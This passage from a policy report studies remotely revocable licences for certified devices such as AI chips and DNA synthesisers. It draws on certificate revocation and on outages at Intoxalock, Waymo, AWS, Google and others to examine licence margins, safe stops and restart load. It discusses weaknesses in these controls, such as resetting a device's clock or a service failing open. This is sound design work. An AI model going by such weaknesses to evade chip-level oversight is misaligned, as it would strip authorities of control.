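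Within days Apple promised three changes over the following year: an encrypted version of the check, strong protections against server failure, and a setting for users to opt out. *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023) records that Apple had removed these promises from its support page by late September 2023. The current version of that page, Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac*, describes an encrypted check for known malware that is "resilient to server failures". It makes no such statement about the check on developers' certificates, which continues, and it lists no setting to opt out of either check.

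### From asking to expiring

Website certificates have since moved towards shorter lifetimes. A browser can use its own clock to detect that a certificate has expired and warn the user without contacting anyone. An attacker cannot defeat this by blocking a message, because the warning remains until the site has a new certificate.

An intermediate step, OCSP Must-Staple, had little success. A website with this type of certificate had to present a recent signed statement that the certificate was still valid, and browsers that supported the feature rejected the certificate if the statement was missing. The website could fetch the statement in advance. Cloudflare did so centrally, usually received statements that were valid for about a week, and supplied them on more than 99.9% of connections. But Chung and colleagues found the feature in only 0.02% of certificates, and neither of the two web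 server programs they tested handled it fully correctly. Firefox was the only major browser to support it.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, closed its OCSP service in August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since each request could show who was visiting which site. The service was also expensive to run and had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt still publishes lists of revoked certificates, and since January 2026 it has also offered any website a certificate that lasts 160 hours, just under a week. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) explains that revocation is so unreliable that a stolen key can remain useful until the certificate expires, which could take up to 90 days with an ordinary certificate. *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, a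 post from ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, says the plan was to leave the addresses for checking revocation out of these short certificates.

Most websites still use the 90-day certificates, and McPherrin says Let's Encrypt has no plans to make the short ones the default, because some website owners have not automated their renewals. But Let's Encrypt will reduce its maximum from 90 days to 45 by February 2028, and industry rules will cap all certificates at 47 days from March 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

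### A licence that outlasts an outage

Certified devices can use the same method. A device with several days left on its licence fails open at first, because it keeps working without contact, and fails closed when the licence runs out. This suits the way q rises the longer a device is silent, since honest owners usually repair a broken connection and thieves don't. In the earlier fleet, 100 stolen and 10,000 honest synthesisers were offline at any moment. If all the stolen ones but only 100 of the honest ones had been offline for more than ten days, q among those machines would be 50%.

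Three lengths of time determine how well this works. The licence length, T, is how long a fresh licence lasts. The renewal margin, m, is how much time is left on the old licence when the device renews it. The outage length, D, is how long no licences can be issued or received. Assume each new licence replaces the old one, so a device renews every T − m days. If renewals are evenly spread, the time left on the fleet's licences is also evenly spread, from m for devices about to renew to T for devices that have just renewed.

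When an outage begins, the devices with less than D left are the ones that will stop before it ends. The share of the fleet that lapses is therefore:

- 0 if D is at most m
- (D − m)/(T − m) if D is between m and T
- 1 if D is greater than T

The revocation delay is the time a device has left on its licence when the authority decides to refuse the next one. Given the same spread, this delay is at most T and averages (T + m)/2.

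Suppose licences last 30 days and the service fails for eight. If devices renew only at the last moment, about 27% of them (8/30) lapse, and the average revocation delay is 15 days. If they renew with ten days left, none lapse, but the average delay rises to 20 days. A shorter licence can avoid that increase, as the last row of this table shows.

| Licence length (T) | Renewal margin (m) | Time between renewals | Share that lapses in an 8-day outage | Average revocation delay | Worst revocation delay |
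|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 days | 30 days | 27% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 10 days | 20 days | 0% | 20 days | 30 days |
| 22 days | 8 days | 14 days | 0% | 15 days | 22 days |

With a 22-day licence and an eight-day margin, the fleet keeps working through the outage, the average delay is the same as in the first row, and the worst delay is eight days shorter. But devices have to renew more often, so a million of them would need about 71,000 licences a day instead of 33,000.

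However, more frequent renewals cannot reduce the delay indefinitely. If every device is to survive an eight-day outage, every device must always have at least eight days left on its licence, whatever the values of T and m, including any the authority has just decided to stop.

The worst delay may also matter more than the average, because a thief who knows the schedule can steal a machine just after it renews and have the full T to use it. For a synthesiser capable of mass harm, the authority might set T to at most 24 hours. If the machine renewed every hour instead of waiting until the last moment, it would have a 23-hour margin against outages instead of none, with the same worst delay. With the short-lived tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, T would be shorter still, and even a brief outage could stop every chip.

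An authority can also try to make D shorter. Petrie, whose licences would last for days, suggests sending them by satellite or carrying them to the chips on a storage device if the usual connection fails. This would help an honest owner whose network is down, but not if the service that signs the licences has failed.

All of this assumes that the device can measure time. An owner who could turn back its clock could keep the licence from expiring. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest giving programs a built-in expiry date and putting the clock inside the secure hardware that runs them.

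### Keeping renewals spread out

Let's Encrypt's *Integration Guide* advises websites to renew a certificate when a third of its life is left, or half if it lasts less than ten days. A 90-day certificate therefore has a renewal margin of 30 days, and a 160-hour certificate has one of 80 hours. If revocation fails completely, the formula gives an average delay of 60 days for the longer certificate and five days for the shorter one.

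An interruption at Let's Encrypt in May 2026 was well within both margins. Let's Encrypt discovered that some of its intermediate certificates, which link website certificates to the authority's root key, lacked a field that industry rules required. It stopped issuing certificates at 18:37 UTC on 8 May and resumed at 21:03, according to the timeline in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026). Websites could keep using their existing certificates, which Let's Encrypt did not revoke, as it explained in *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). An authority for certified devices might also need to stop issuing licences while it investigates its own mistake, and it can do so more readily if a pause of a few hours won't stop the fleet.

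A margin doesn't help a device that has no licence yet. A new website that applied for its first certificate during those two and a half hours had to wait. A new synthesiser would have to wait too, as would one of Petrie's chips after a power cut. The *Integration Guide* warns of a similar problem with websites that run on temporary servers. If the owner doesn't store the certificates safely and has to recreate all the servers at once, the site may be down for days.

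The formula for lapses also depends on evenly spread renewals, which have to be planned. Suppose a hospital group installs all its devices on one day and they renew together every 30 days, with no margin. An eight-day outage that begins at a random time has a 27% chance of stopping all of them and otherwise stops none. The average loss is the same as with spread renewals, but losing every device at once is much worse for the hospitals.

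The online shopping company Shopify tried to avoid such clusters among the certificates for its merchants' websites by delaying each renewal by a random period of up to 72 hours, but Silverman (2026), an engineer there, reports that large bursts could still occur. Shopify now asks Let's Encrypt when to renew each certificate. Let's Encrypt suggests times that spread out the load, and can suggest an earlier time if it has to revoke a certificate. This speeds up replacement for honest owners, but it would not shorten the revocation delay for stolen devices, because a thief would ignore the suggestion.

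The wait between retries also uses up part of the margin. The *Integration Guide* suggests that a website whose renewal fails should try again after one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes, and then once a day. A device on this schedule might not contact the service until almost a day after a long outage ends. The margin should therefore be at least a day longer than the longest outage the fleet is meant to survive.

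The service also needs spare capacity to catch up quickly after an outage. With 30-day licences and a ten-day margin, it normally renews 5% of the fleet each day. After an eight-day outage, 40% of the fleet is waiting, and the devices that have waited longest have two days left on their licences. A service that can handle only 5% a day could prevent lapses by renewing the most urgent licences first. But other devices would keep falling due for the next 12 days, so the queue would take 20 days to clear. Until then, devices would renew with two days left instead of ten, and a second outage of three days would stop some of them. With twice the capacity, the service would clear the queue in eight days and restore the full margin.

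## Outages that left certified devices unusable

In March 2026 a cyberattack on the American company Intoxalock left some customers unable to start their cars for up to eight days. Intoxalock makes ignition interlocks, breathalysers that keep a car from starting until the driver gives a sober breath sample. States require many people with drunk-driving convictions to use them, and private companies maintain them. The outage is probably the closest existing parallel to a certified fleet losing its licence service.

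### How an interlock runs out of permission

An interlock can test a driver's breath without outside help, but a service centre must recalibrate its sensor every 30 to 120 days, depending on the state, to keep it accurate, according to Intoxalock's *All About Ignition Interlock Device Calibration*. The device counts down to the due date and locks the ignition if the driver misses it. A calibration works like a licence, where the interval between calibrations is the licence length, T, and the number of days by which a driver comes early is the renewal margin, m.

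The state is the authority, since it sets how often the devices must be calibrated and judges drivers who miss a calibration. Intoxalock is the licence service, and its service centres calibrate the devices with equipment that depends on the company's computers.

Some states give drivers very little leeway on calibration deadlines. *Maintenance and calibration of IID device* (2005), a Connecticut regulation, requires an inspection every 25 to 30 days. Drivers who don't bring their cars in lose their driving licences, according to Connecticut DMV's *Ignition Interlock Device Program*. Massachusetts uses the same interval. Under its Registry of Motor Vehicles' *Ignition Interlock Operator's Affidavit*, which drivers must sign, the car locks immediately after the 30th day and only the service provider can release it. Neither the registry nor the provider can offer a grace period, whereas a driver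 who fails two breath tests when starting the car has 48 hours to reach the provider before the lock becomes permanent.

Drivers who keep to this schedule renew with at most five days left, so an eight-day outage was certain to prevent some of them from renewing in time.

### Eight days without calibrations

The attack on Intoxalock came on Saturday 14 March. The company said hackers were overloading its servers, according to WFTV's *Intoxalock resumes calibrations, installations after cyberattack*. Connecticut Public's *CT drivers caught up in cyberattack on breathalyzer company* (2026) reports that the company also said it had paused some systems as a precaution, so the stoppage may have been partly its own choice. Let's Encrypt also chose to pause in May 2026, but it resumed within hours.

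Intoxalock (2026) posted these updates on its status page:

| Date | Announcement |
|---|---|
| Sunday 15 March, evening | The company is investigating a "cybersecurity event" |
| Monday 16 March | Customers can get support by text message |
| Tuesday 17 March | Existing devices still work; no new installations until after 20 March |
| Wednesday 18 March, morning | Service centres can extend calibration dates by 10 days; the company will reimburse towing |
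| Friday 20 March | No new installations until after 22 March |
| Sunday 22 March, 5:30 pm Eastern | Calibrations and installations resume |

Intoxalock had to write new software before it could offer the extension, which arrived on the fifth day. Its spokesperson, Rachael Larson, described the process in an email reproduced in Landes's *Cyberattack on Vehicle Breathalyzer System Leaves Drivers Stranded Across the U.S.* The company sent a new app to its calibration equipment and coordinated the change with state regulators. Drivers then had to bring their cars to a service centre to get the ten-day extension. Anyone whose car had already locked needed a tow truck.

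Some drivers could not get the extension because of their state or their model of interlock. Intoxalock's status page lists Michigan and Washington as excluded and gives Tennessee a separate deadline of 24 March. Landes lists Arkansas, Massachusetts, Michigan and Washington as excluded, while WFTV lists Massachusetts, Maine, Tennessee and Washington. The lists probably differ because states agreed to the extension at different times. WFTV also reports that a newer model of interlock in Pennsylvania could not accept the extension, although most users there had the older one.

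Once the systems were back, drivers without an extension had to take their cars to a service centre. Drivers with an extension had a new deadline. In Tennessee, it fell two days after the systems came back, when Intoxalock was warning of longer waits for support, and a driver there who missed it risked having to start the interlock programme over.

The outage also affected people who didn't yet have a device. In Connecticut, some drivers with suspended licences must install an interlock before they can drive again, so they couldn't resume driving while installations were paused. Drivers whose devices had locked after a failed breath test needed a calibration to unlock them, as did drivers who had missed a calibration date.

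### What the states could do

On 17 March, the day before the extension, Oklahoma's Board of Tests for Alcohol and Drug Influence told drivers that their legal duties had not changed. Smith (2026) wrote in *Notice to IDAP Participants Regarding Intoxalock Ignition Interlock Service Disruption* that the Board "does not operate, control, or maintain" the devices. The Board told drivers with problems to contact Intoxalock and keep records of every message and attempt at service. It would later decide whether each driver had complied, based on all the circumstances.

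A driver in Oklahoma could lose the use of a car through someone else's failure and not know whether the state would count the lockout as a violation. Under the harsher Massachusetts form, the registry presumes that the driver caused any lockout, and the driver has 30 days to contest it before a hearings officer.

Massachusetts had been more lenient in 2021, when malware stopped its car inspections. The registry gave drivers whose inspection stickers had expired at the end of March until the end of April (WBUR, 2021). This extension was easy to grant because a car with an expired sticker still starts, so the state only had to tell police and inspectors to overlook the date. An interlock keeps a car from starting after a missed calibration, so even if the state forgives the delay, someone still has to change the setting in each car.

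Switching to another company was not much quicker. Maine drivers could look for another approved vendor, according to 92 Moose (2026), a local radio station. But a locked car would still need a tow, and some states have to approve the change. The Massachusetts Registry of Motor Vehicles takes three to five business days to answer such a request, according to its *Submit Ignition Interlock Device Service Requests online!*. A driver who applied on Monday 16 March might not have heard back until the following Monday, after Intoxalock's systems had recovered.

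### How many drivers could not start their cars

Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026) puts the number of stranded drivers in the thousands. Most devices kept working throughout the outage because their calibrations were not yet due. Many reports gave the number stranded as 150,000. For example, Mugglehead's *Iowa breathalyzer company gets systems back online after 8-day cyberattack outage* (2026) says that roughly 150,000 drivers in 46 states could not start their vehicles, but its subheading gives that figure as the approximate number of Americans who have an Intoxalock device in their vehicle.

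The only published estimate of the share of customers affected is for Connecticut. On 21 March, a week into the outage, Intoxalock told Connecticut Public that 7 to 10% of its about 6,000 customers in the state (420 to 600 people) would have needed a calibration since the attack.

A share of 7 to 10% is surprisingly low. If every driver renews on the last possible day, the lapse formula from the previous section reduces to D/T, the length of the outage divided by the interval between calibrations. For a seven-day outage, that share implies an average interval of 70 to 100 days. Connecticut Public says that some drivers in the state need a calibration every 25 to 30 days, but the regulation, as it stood at the end of 2024, applies that interval to every interlock. With a 30-day interval, about 23% of customers, or 1,400 people, would have come due during the outage.

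Early visits could explain the difference. If every driver came on day 25, five days early, only (7 − 5)/(30 − 5), or 8%, would have passed the 30-day limit after a week. If drivers came three days early on average, the share would be about 15%. Intoxalock's estimate therefore fits the regulation if it counted only drivers who had passed their final date, and if nearly all drivers normally came as early as the rules allow. The estimate may instead have been too low, and the company had an obvious interest in reporting a small number.

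The same arithmetic gives a rough national range. If all 150,000 drivers renewed at the last moment, about 10,000 would have come due in eight days with 120-day intervals, or 40,000 with 30-day intervals. About half of these would have come due before the extension became available. The number of locked cars is probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands, but Larson said she could not give an exact figure.

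One auto shop in Maine had a car park full of immobilised cars for at least a week, according to Security Boulevard. *Litigation grows against Iowa maker of ignition locks* (Kauffman, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Derrick Curry, an Illinois driver who says he paid more than $1,000 for towing and lost his job because he could not get to work. Curry also alleges that his car shut off while he was driving it. A missed calibration should only prevent a car from starting, so if that is true, something else also went wrong.

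Curry's suit and four others, now combined into one, accuse Intoxalock of poor security and allege that the hackers stole customers' data. The company had said during the outage that user data was safe. In July a judge paused the case until February 2027 because Intoxalock had not finished investigating the attack. More than four months after its systems came back, the company still could not tell the court how many customers were affected.

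### Porsches that locked themselves in Russia

Unlike Intoxalock's drivers, who knew in advance when their devices would lock, Porsche owners in Russia had no warning. Rolf, the country's largest dealership group, saw a surge in repair requests from 28 November 2025, and hundreds of cars became undriveable. Drivers in Moscow, Krasnodar and other cities reported that their engines shut down suddenly or stopped receiving fuel, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars*.

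Dealers and owners linked the problem to the Vehicle Tracking System, a factory-installed alarm with a satellite link. Yulia Trushkova, Rolf's service director, told the Russian news outlet RBC that all combustion-engine models had lost their connection and that any of them could lock (Paganini, 2025, *Porsche outage in Russia serves as a reminder of the risks*).

The alarm apparently treated the loss of contact as a sign of theft, but nobody has published the rule it follows. If losing contact were enough to lock a car, every Porsche that lost its connection should have locked, but only hundreds were reported to have done so. The alarm may wait before locking the car, or it may need a second trigger.

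A Rolf representative told RBC that someone might have locked the cars deliberately. Neither The Moscow Times nor Paganini found any evidence of this. Porsche stopped deliveries to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so sabotage or retaliation is easy to believe, but neglect is also plausible. A failed server, a lapsed contract with a satellite company or local jamming could each have cut the connection, and the locked cars would look the same to a dealer in Moscow. Porsche had not commented by 7 December, and Rolf was still looking for the cause.

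In the meantime, owners found ways to get around the lock. Some disabled or restarted the tracking system, and others disconnected the battery for up to ten hours. Rolf's mechanics took the alarm unit apart and reset it. These methods got owners moving again without Porsche's help, but a thief with a garage and a night to work could have used them too.

### Certificates that reached their last day

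A fleet of devices can also stop working because a date has passed, without an attacker or a network fault. On 9 March 2025, phones could not connect to Google's second-generation Chromecast, a small device that plays video from a phone on a television. An error message described the Chromecast as untrusted. The Chromecast Audio, a similar device for speakers, failed too.

The phone's software checks a certificate in each Chromecast to confirm that Google approved the hardware. Tom Hebb, a software engineer who had studied the devices, traced the failure to an intermediate certificate that had expired ten years after Google issued it. The hardware was unchanged, and some users reported that their Chromecasts worked again if they set their phones' clocks back.

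An expired intermediate certificate stops a whole product line at once, much as a shared renewal date can stop all the hospital group's devices. Every working Chromecast passed the check until the certificate expired, and then all of them failed it. Renewing the individual devices earlier would not have helped, because the expired certificate belonged to Google.

Google began sending out a fix within days. The Chromecasts could still reach the internet, so most of them received it automatically. Some owners had already tried a factory reset before Google asked them not to. They had to wait for a new version of the phone app used for setup, because the existing version did not accept their devices as trusted.

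On 7 March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets, made by Facebook, stopped working around the world because a certificate used to sign part of their PC software had expired. The expired certificate also blocked the normal update system, so owners had to download the repair and run it themselves.

A trusted timestamp could have prevented the Rift failure. It shows that the software was signed while the certificate was valid, so a computer can keep accepting the software after the certificate expires. This suits a program meant to work indefinitely, but not a licence that an authority wants to expire. Designers therefore need to decide, for each signature on a device, whether its expiry should stop anything from working.

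### How relief reached the devices

In all four cases, locked-out owners were among the first to notice the problem. The companies differed more in how they could respond.

| Case | Who could grant relief | How it reached the device |
|---|---|---|
| Intoxalock | The company, with the agreement of each state | A new app at service centres, to which drivers brought or towed their cars |
| Porsche in Russia | Presumably Porsche, which had not commented by 7 December | Owners and mechanics bypassed the alarm by hand |
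| Chromecast | Google | An automatic update, or a new phone app for devices that owners had reset |
| Oculus Rift | Oculus | A repair program that owners downloaded themselves |

Devices were easiest to fix when the company could reach them without relying on the part that had failed. Google could still reach most Chromecasts, but Oculus's update system depended on the same certificate as the headset. An authority for certified devices would need to check for such dependencies before an outage, for example by letting every certificate in a test device expire and then trying to repair the device.

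Intoxalock could deliver extensions through its service centres, but it had none ready to send and needed the states' cooperation. Both could have been arranged in advance. A state could agree that if calibrations stop for more than a day, every service centre may grant a ten-day extension, and the company could keep the necessary software on its equipment. Drivers would still have to reach a service centre before their cars locked.

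A grace period built into the device avoids even that journey. LifeSafer, another interlock company, says its devices allow 3 to 10 days after a missed service date. If service intervals were 30 days and drivers renewed on the last day, a ten-day grace period would have kept every driver's device working throughout the eight-day outage. A three-day period would have reduced the share of drivers who lapsed from 27% to 17%.

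The drawback is that the device gives the same extra days to a driver who is avoiding calibration. The risk is modest for an interlock that keeps testing the driver's breath during the extension, as Intoxalock's devices did. With a DNA synthesiser, the extension would give someone who wanted to misuse it ten more days to make a pathogen.

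## Stopping safely and starting again

An ignition interlock that locks on schedule keeps a parked car from starting. Derrick Curry alleges that his car shut off while he was driving, which would be much more dangerous. Failing closed only removes a device's permission to run, so its designers still have to decide what the machine physically does next.

### What counts as a safe stop

A safe state is a condition in which a stopped or restricted machine endangers nobody. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) uses a slightly weaker definition, which allows some risk but not an "unreasonable" one. It also repeats the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz's point that a safe state is a property of the object under control, not of the computer that controls it. A machine may therefore still be dangerous after the chip steering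 it has switched itself off.

A tractor is safe once it has stopped. The farmer may lose a crop if it is stopped at harvest time, but the car-safety standard that Stolte and colleagues draw on counts only injury and damage to health as harm. A car in a junction or an aircraft in flight has to finish a manoeuvre before it can stop safely, and a ventilator cannot safely stop while a patient depends on it.

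For some machines, whether stopping is safe depends on how many stop at once. Solar inverters convert the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses, and one household's inverter can switch off without anyone noticing. But if 600,000 inverters supplying 5 kilowatts each switched off in the same second, the grid would lose 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. A region might then lose power, a danger that tests on a single inverter would not reveal.

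Stolte and colleagues sort systems by how they respond to a particular fault:

| Response | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Keeps working at full performance | Steering with two motors, either of which is strong enough alone |
| Fail-degraded | Keeps working safely at reduced performance | A car engine in "limp-home" mode |
| Fail-safe | Stops working and stays in a safe state | A parked tractor that will not start |
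| Fail-unsafe | Cannot stay in a safe state | A ventilator that stops while a patient needs it |

The steering example also shows why engineers have to consider the whole machine. Going limp is a safe state for a faulty motor, but the car is safe only if the other motor can still steer it.

For self-driving cars, the usual term is "minimal risk condition", which BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. It is less clear whether stopping in a lane of moving traffic qualifies. Stanford CIS (2022) published a proposal to distinguish the best stop the driving system can manage from the stop one should expect, given the condition of the road and the rest of the vehicle. For example, a car that loses its sensors when it hits a deer may stop in its lane because it cannot find the hard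 shoulder. That may be the best the system can do, but it still counts as a failure of the driving system, because the car still runs and the shoulder is clear. Without this distinction, any system that can brake would meet the standard.

The same test applies to licences. If a car stops in a junction because its licence has run out, when nothing about the car or the road required it to stop there, the licensing system has failed. The simplest remedy is to check the licence before the journey. An aircraft could refuse to take off unless its licence covered the whole flight and a possible diversion. The authority would then have to accept a delay at least that long before a revocation took effect.

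Petrie's off-switch reserves no allowance for an orderly stop. Some of the chip's blocks are busier than others, so their allowances would probably run out at different times. The chip might then produce wrong results before it stopped completely. A vehicle that relied on such a chip would need software to track the lowest allowance and park the vehicle before any block's allowance ran out.

### Waymo's cars in a blackout

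On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Many of the cars were waiting for an answer from a remote human, much as a certified device might wait to hear from its authority, although no licence had expired.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that the assistants fell behind.

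In a timeline for California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the first traffic signals went dark at about noon and that its cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 3 pm the company began recalling cars because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual level, and answers slowed. At 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

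Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops were due to ordinary traffic rather than dark signals.

The remaining stops had serious effects. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transport agency, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. SFCTA also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to be the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

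Waymo has not disclosed how many assistants it has for each car, so this example of how fast a queue can grow uses invented numbers. Suppose the assistants can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive five. If a blackout raises demand to 12 requests a minute, 20% above capacity, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask for help will wait 12 minutes.

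Experts disagreed at first about the cause. Some suspected that the blackout had interrupted mobile service and cut the cars off from their assistants, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits his view better.

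Bryant Walker Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse than a shortage of assistants alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the assistants might have needed to free certain cars first. A system that treats each car separately may not be able to identify those cars.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that this was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Koopman was more worried about an earthquake, and Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes him as saying that regulators should require some proof that the cars would handle one properly. An earthquake could take down the mobile network as well as the power supply, and then the cars would get no answers.

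Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also adjusted its driving system, given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a way to prioritise urgent problems. But it would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

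Marking a region could greatly reduce the load, because one human decision would replace many separate requests. A licence service could similarly publish one signed message extending every licence in a blacked-out region, although this would also extend the licences of any stolen devices there. Petrie's chips could not use such a message, because each licence works only for one block's current random number.

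Later incidents had different causes, so they don't show whether the changes would work in another blackout. Over the Fourth of July in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, Waymo paused its service there after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

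### Partial stops

Reducing a fleet before a storm is one kind of partial stop. A single device can also stop partially by finishing its current tasks but refusing new ones, working more slowly, or keeping only a minimum function.

An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in October 2025 was an unplanned example of the first approach. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the company's physical servers hold leases from a management system, which checks each server every few minutes. When a database failed, the checks failed too and the leases began to expire. Servers without a lease could not take on new work, but customers' programs already running on them were unaffected.

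Letting a device finish its current task works only if the task ends soon and is harmless. Training a large AI model can take months, so a chip without a licence might get only enough time to save its work. A DNA synthesiser should probably stop immediately, because the order in progress may be the dangerous one. Its operator would lose some chemicals and have to start the order again.

Slowing down suits machines that become less dangerous at low power, such as a car in limp-home mode or a chip that drops to 1% of its speed without a licence. If the 600,000 solar inverters reduced their output evenly over an hour, the grid would lose 50 megawatts a minute instead of 3 gigawatts at once, which would give its operators time to start other power stations.

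A ventilator without a licence could keep its current patient breathing but block new software. However, an authority can never revoke a minimum function that works without a licence. If a fault made that function dangerous, someone would have to go to the hospital and replace the ventilator. Designers therefore need to keep the minimum function small and check it especially carefully.

### A billion licences at once

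A licence service can face its heaviest load just after an outage ends. Petrie's chips lose their remaining allowance in a power cut. If his example fleet of a million chips with 1,000 blocks each restarted together, it would request a billion licences at once. A service built for the average load of about 23,000 licences a second would take 12 hours to issue them.

One power cut is unlikely to stop a million chips spread across many data centres, most of which have batteries and generators. A firmware update that made every chip restart could stop them more easily.

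The order in which the service signs the licences also matters, because a chip gives correct results only if all its blocks are working. If the service completes one chip before it starts on the next, half the fleet is running after six hours. If it signs the billion requests in random order, then once it has signed a share f of them, the chance that a particular chip has all 1,000 of its licences is f<sup>1000</sup>. With 99% signed, after 11 hours and 53 minutes, only about 43 of the million chips could start. Each of Petrie's chips gathers its blocks' random numbers together, so a service could easily handle them as one batch.

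Spare capacity shortens the wait. The table assumes signing equipment like that of Let's Encrypt, where a pair of modules makes about 20,000 signatures a second (Aas, 2021, *Preparing to Issue 200 Million Certificates in 24 Hours*).

| Capacity compared with the average load | Licences per second | Pairs of signing modules | Time to restart the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 23,000 | 2 | 12 hours |
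| 12 times | 278,000 | 14 | 1 hour |
| 100 times | 2.3 million | 116 | 7 minutes |

Let's Encrypt planned for a hundredfold reserve. In 2021 it issued nearly two million certificates on a normal day and was preparing to issue 200 million in a day, in case a bug forced it to replace every certificate within 24 hours. A bug had affected three million certificates the year before. Aas also identified the database, the internal network and the internet connections as bottlenecks, so buying more signing modules would not have been enough.

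The service could also reduce the number of signatures by using a Merkle tree, a standard way to combine many pieces of data into one short code. It would then sign once for all the random numbers on a chip. Each block would receive that signature and about ten extra codes to confirm that its own number was included. The fleet would need a million signatures, which would take about 43 seconds at the average rate. But each block would probably need more circuitry to check the codes.

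Even a service with enough capacity for normal use can get stuck during a restart. In the Amazon outage, the database recovered at 2:25 am, and the management system began trying to renew leases with all the servers that had lost them. So many servers needed leases that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". At 4:14 am its engineers began limiting new requests and restarting parts of the management system to clear the queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease again, but new launches did not work normally until the afternoon.

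Petrie's chips could cause a similar collapse. If chips timed out and generated new random numbers, the service would spend its time signing licences for the old numbers, which no chip could use. Each chip should therefore keep its numbers until it receives an answer.

Google had a related problem in June 2025 with Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to its cloud services have permission. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report. A policy change with blank fields spread around the world within seconds and made Service Control crash repeatedly. Engineers bypassed the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes. But in some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all relied on. One of those regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes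 to recover.

Randomised exponential backoff is the usual protection, and Google said it was missing. Each machine waits for a random time before it tries again, and waits longer after each failure, which spreads out the load. A licence service could also give each data centre a time to restart, starting with those that run hospital systems.

Google also decided that Service Control should fail open in future, so that requests still go through if a check fails. Failing open is reasonable for a system that mostly enforces usage limits and policies for paying customers, but if chips that an authority wants to be able to stop worked this way, an attacker could remove the control by crashing the service.

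### When the licence service needs a licence

Suppose a licence service runs on chips from the fleet it licenses. After a power cut, those chips need licences before they can work, but no working chip is left to issue them. Signing licences does not require AI chips, so the authority can avoid this deadlock by using ordinary processors and signing modules that start without a licence.

Indirect dependencies are harder to find. Google's status page ran on the same infrastructure that had failed, so the company did not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Waymo needed to return its cars to its depots during the blackout, but some of its facilities had also lost power.

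The risk grows as more kinds of machine need licences. If solar inverters needed them to restart after a blackout, they might be unable to restart because the licence service had also lost power. The service would need its own generators, and enough power stations to restart the grid would have to be able to start without a licence.

An authority could look for such loops by building a small copy of the whole system, switching everything off and starting it again without outside help. It would also have to simulate the load from a full fleet, since a few hundred test devices would not overload the queue. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for recovering the leases when their system collapsed. The company has since said it is building tests of that recovery at scale.

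## Makers that disable products after sale, and the laws that limit them

Most of the stoppages described so far were accidents, but makers also disable products or remove functions on purpose, and owners often find out only when something stops working. Most of the laws that limit this apply to sellers and lenders, so a public authority that could stop certified devices would be subject to different rules.

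### Books, consoles and a used car

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* that customers had bought for their Kindle e-readers. Customers noticed on 16 July that the books were gone, and Amazon then emailed them to promise a refund, according to eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?* Amazon explained that the publisher did not own the rights, so the deletion corrected a mistaken sale.

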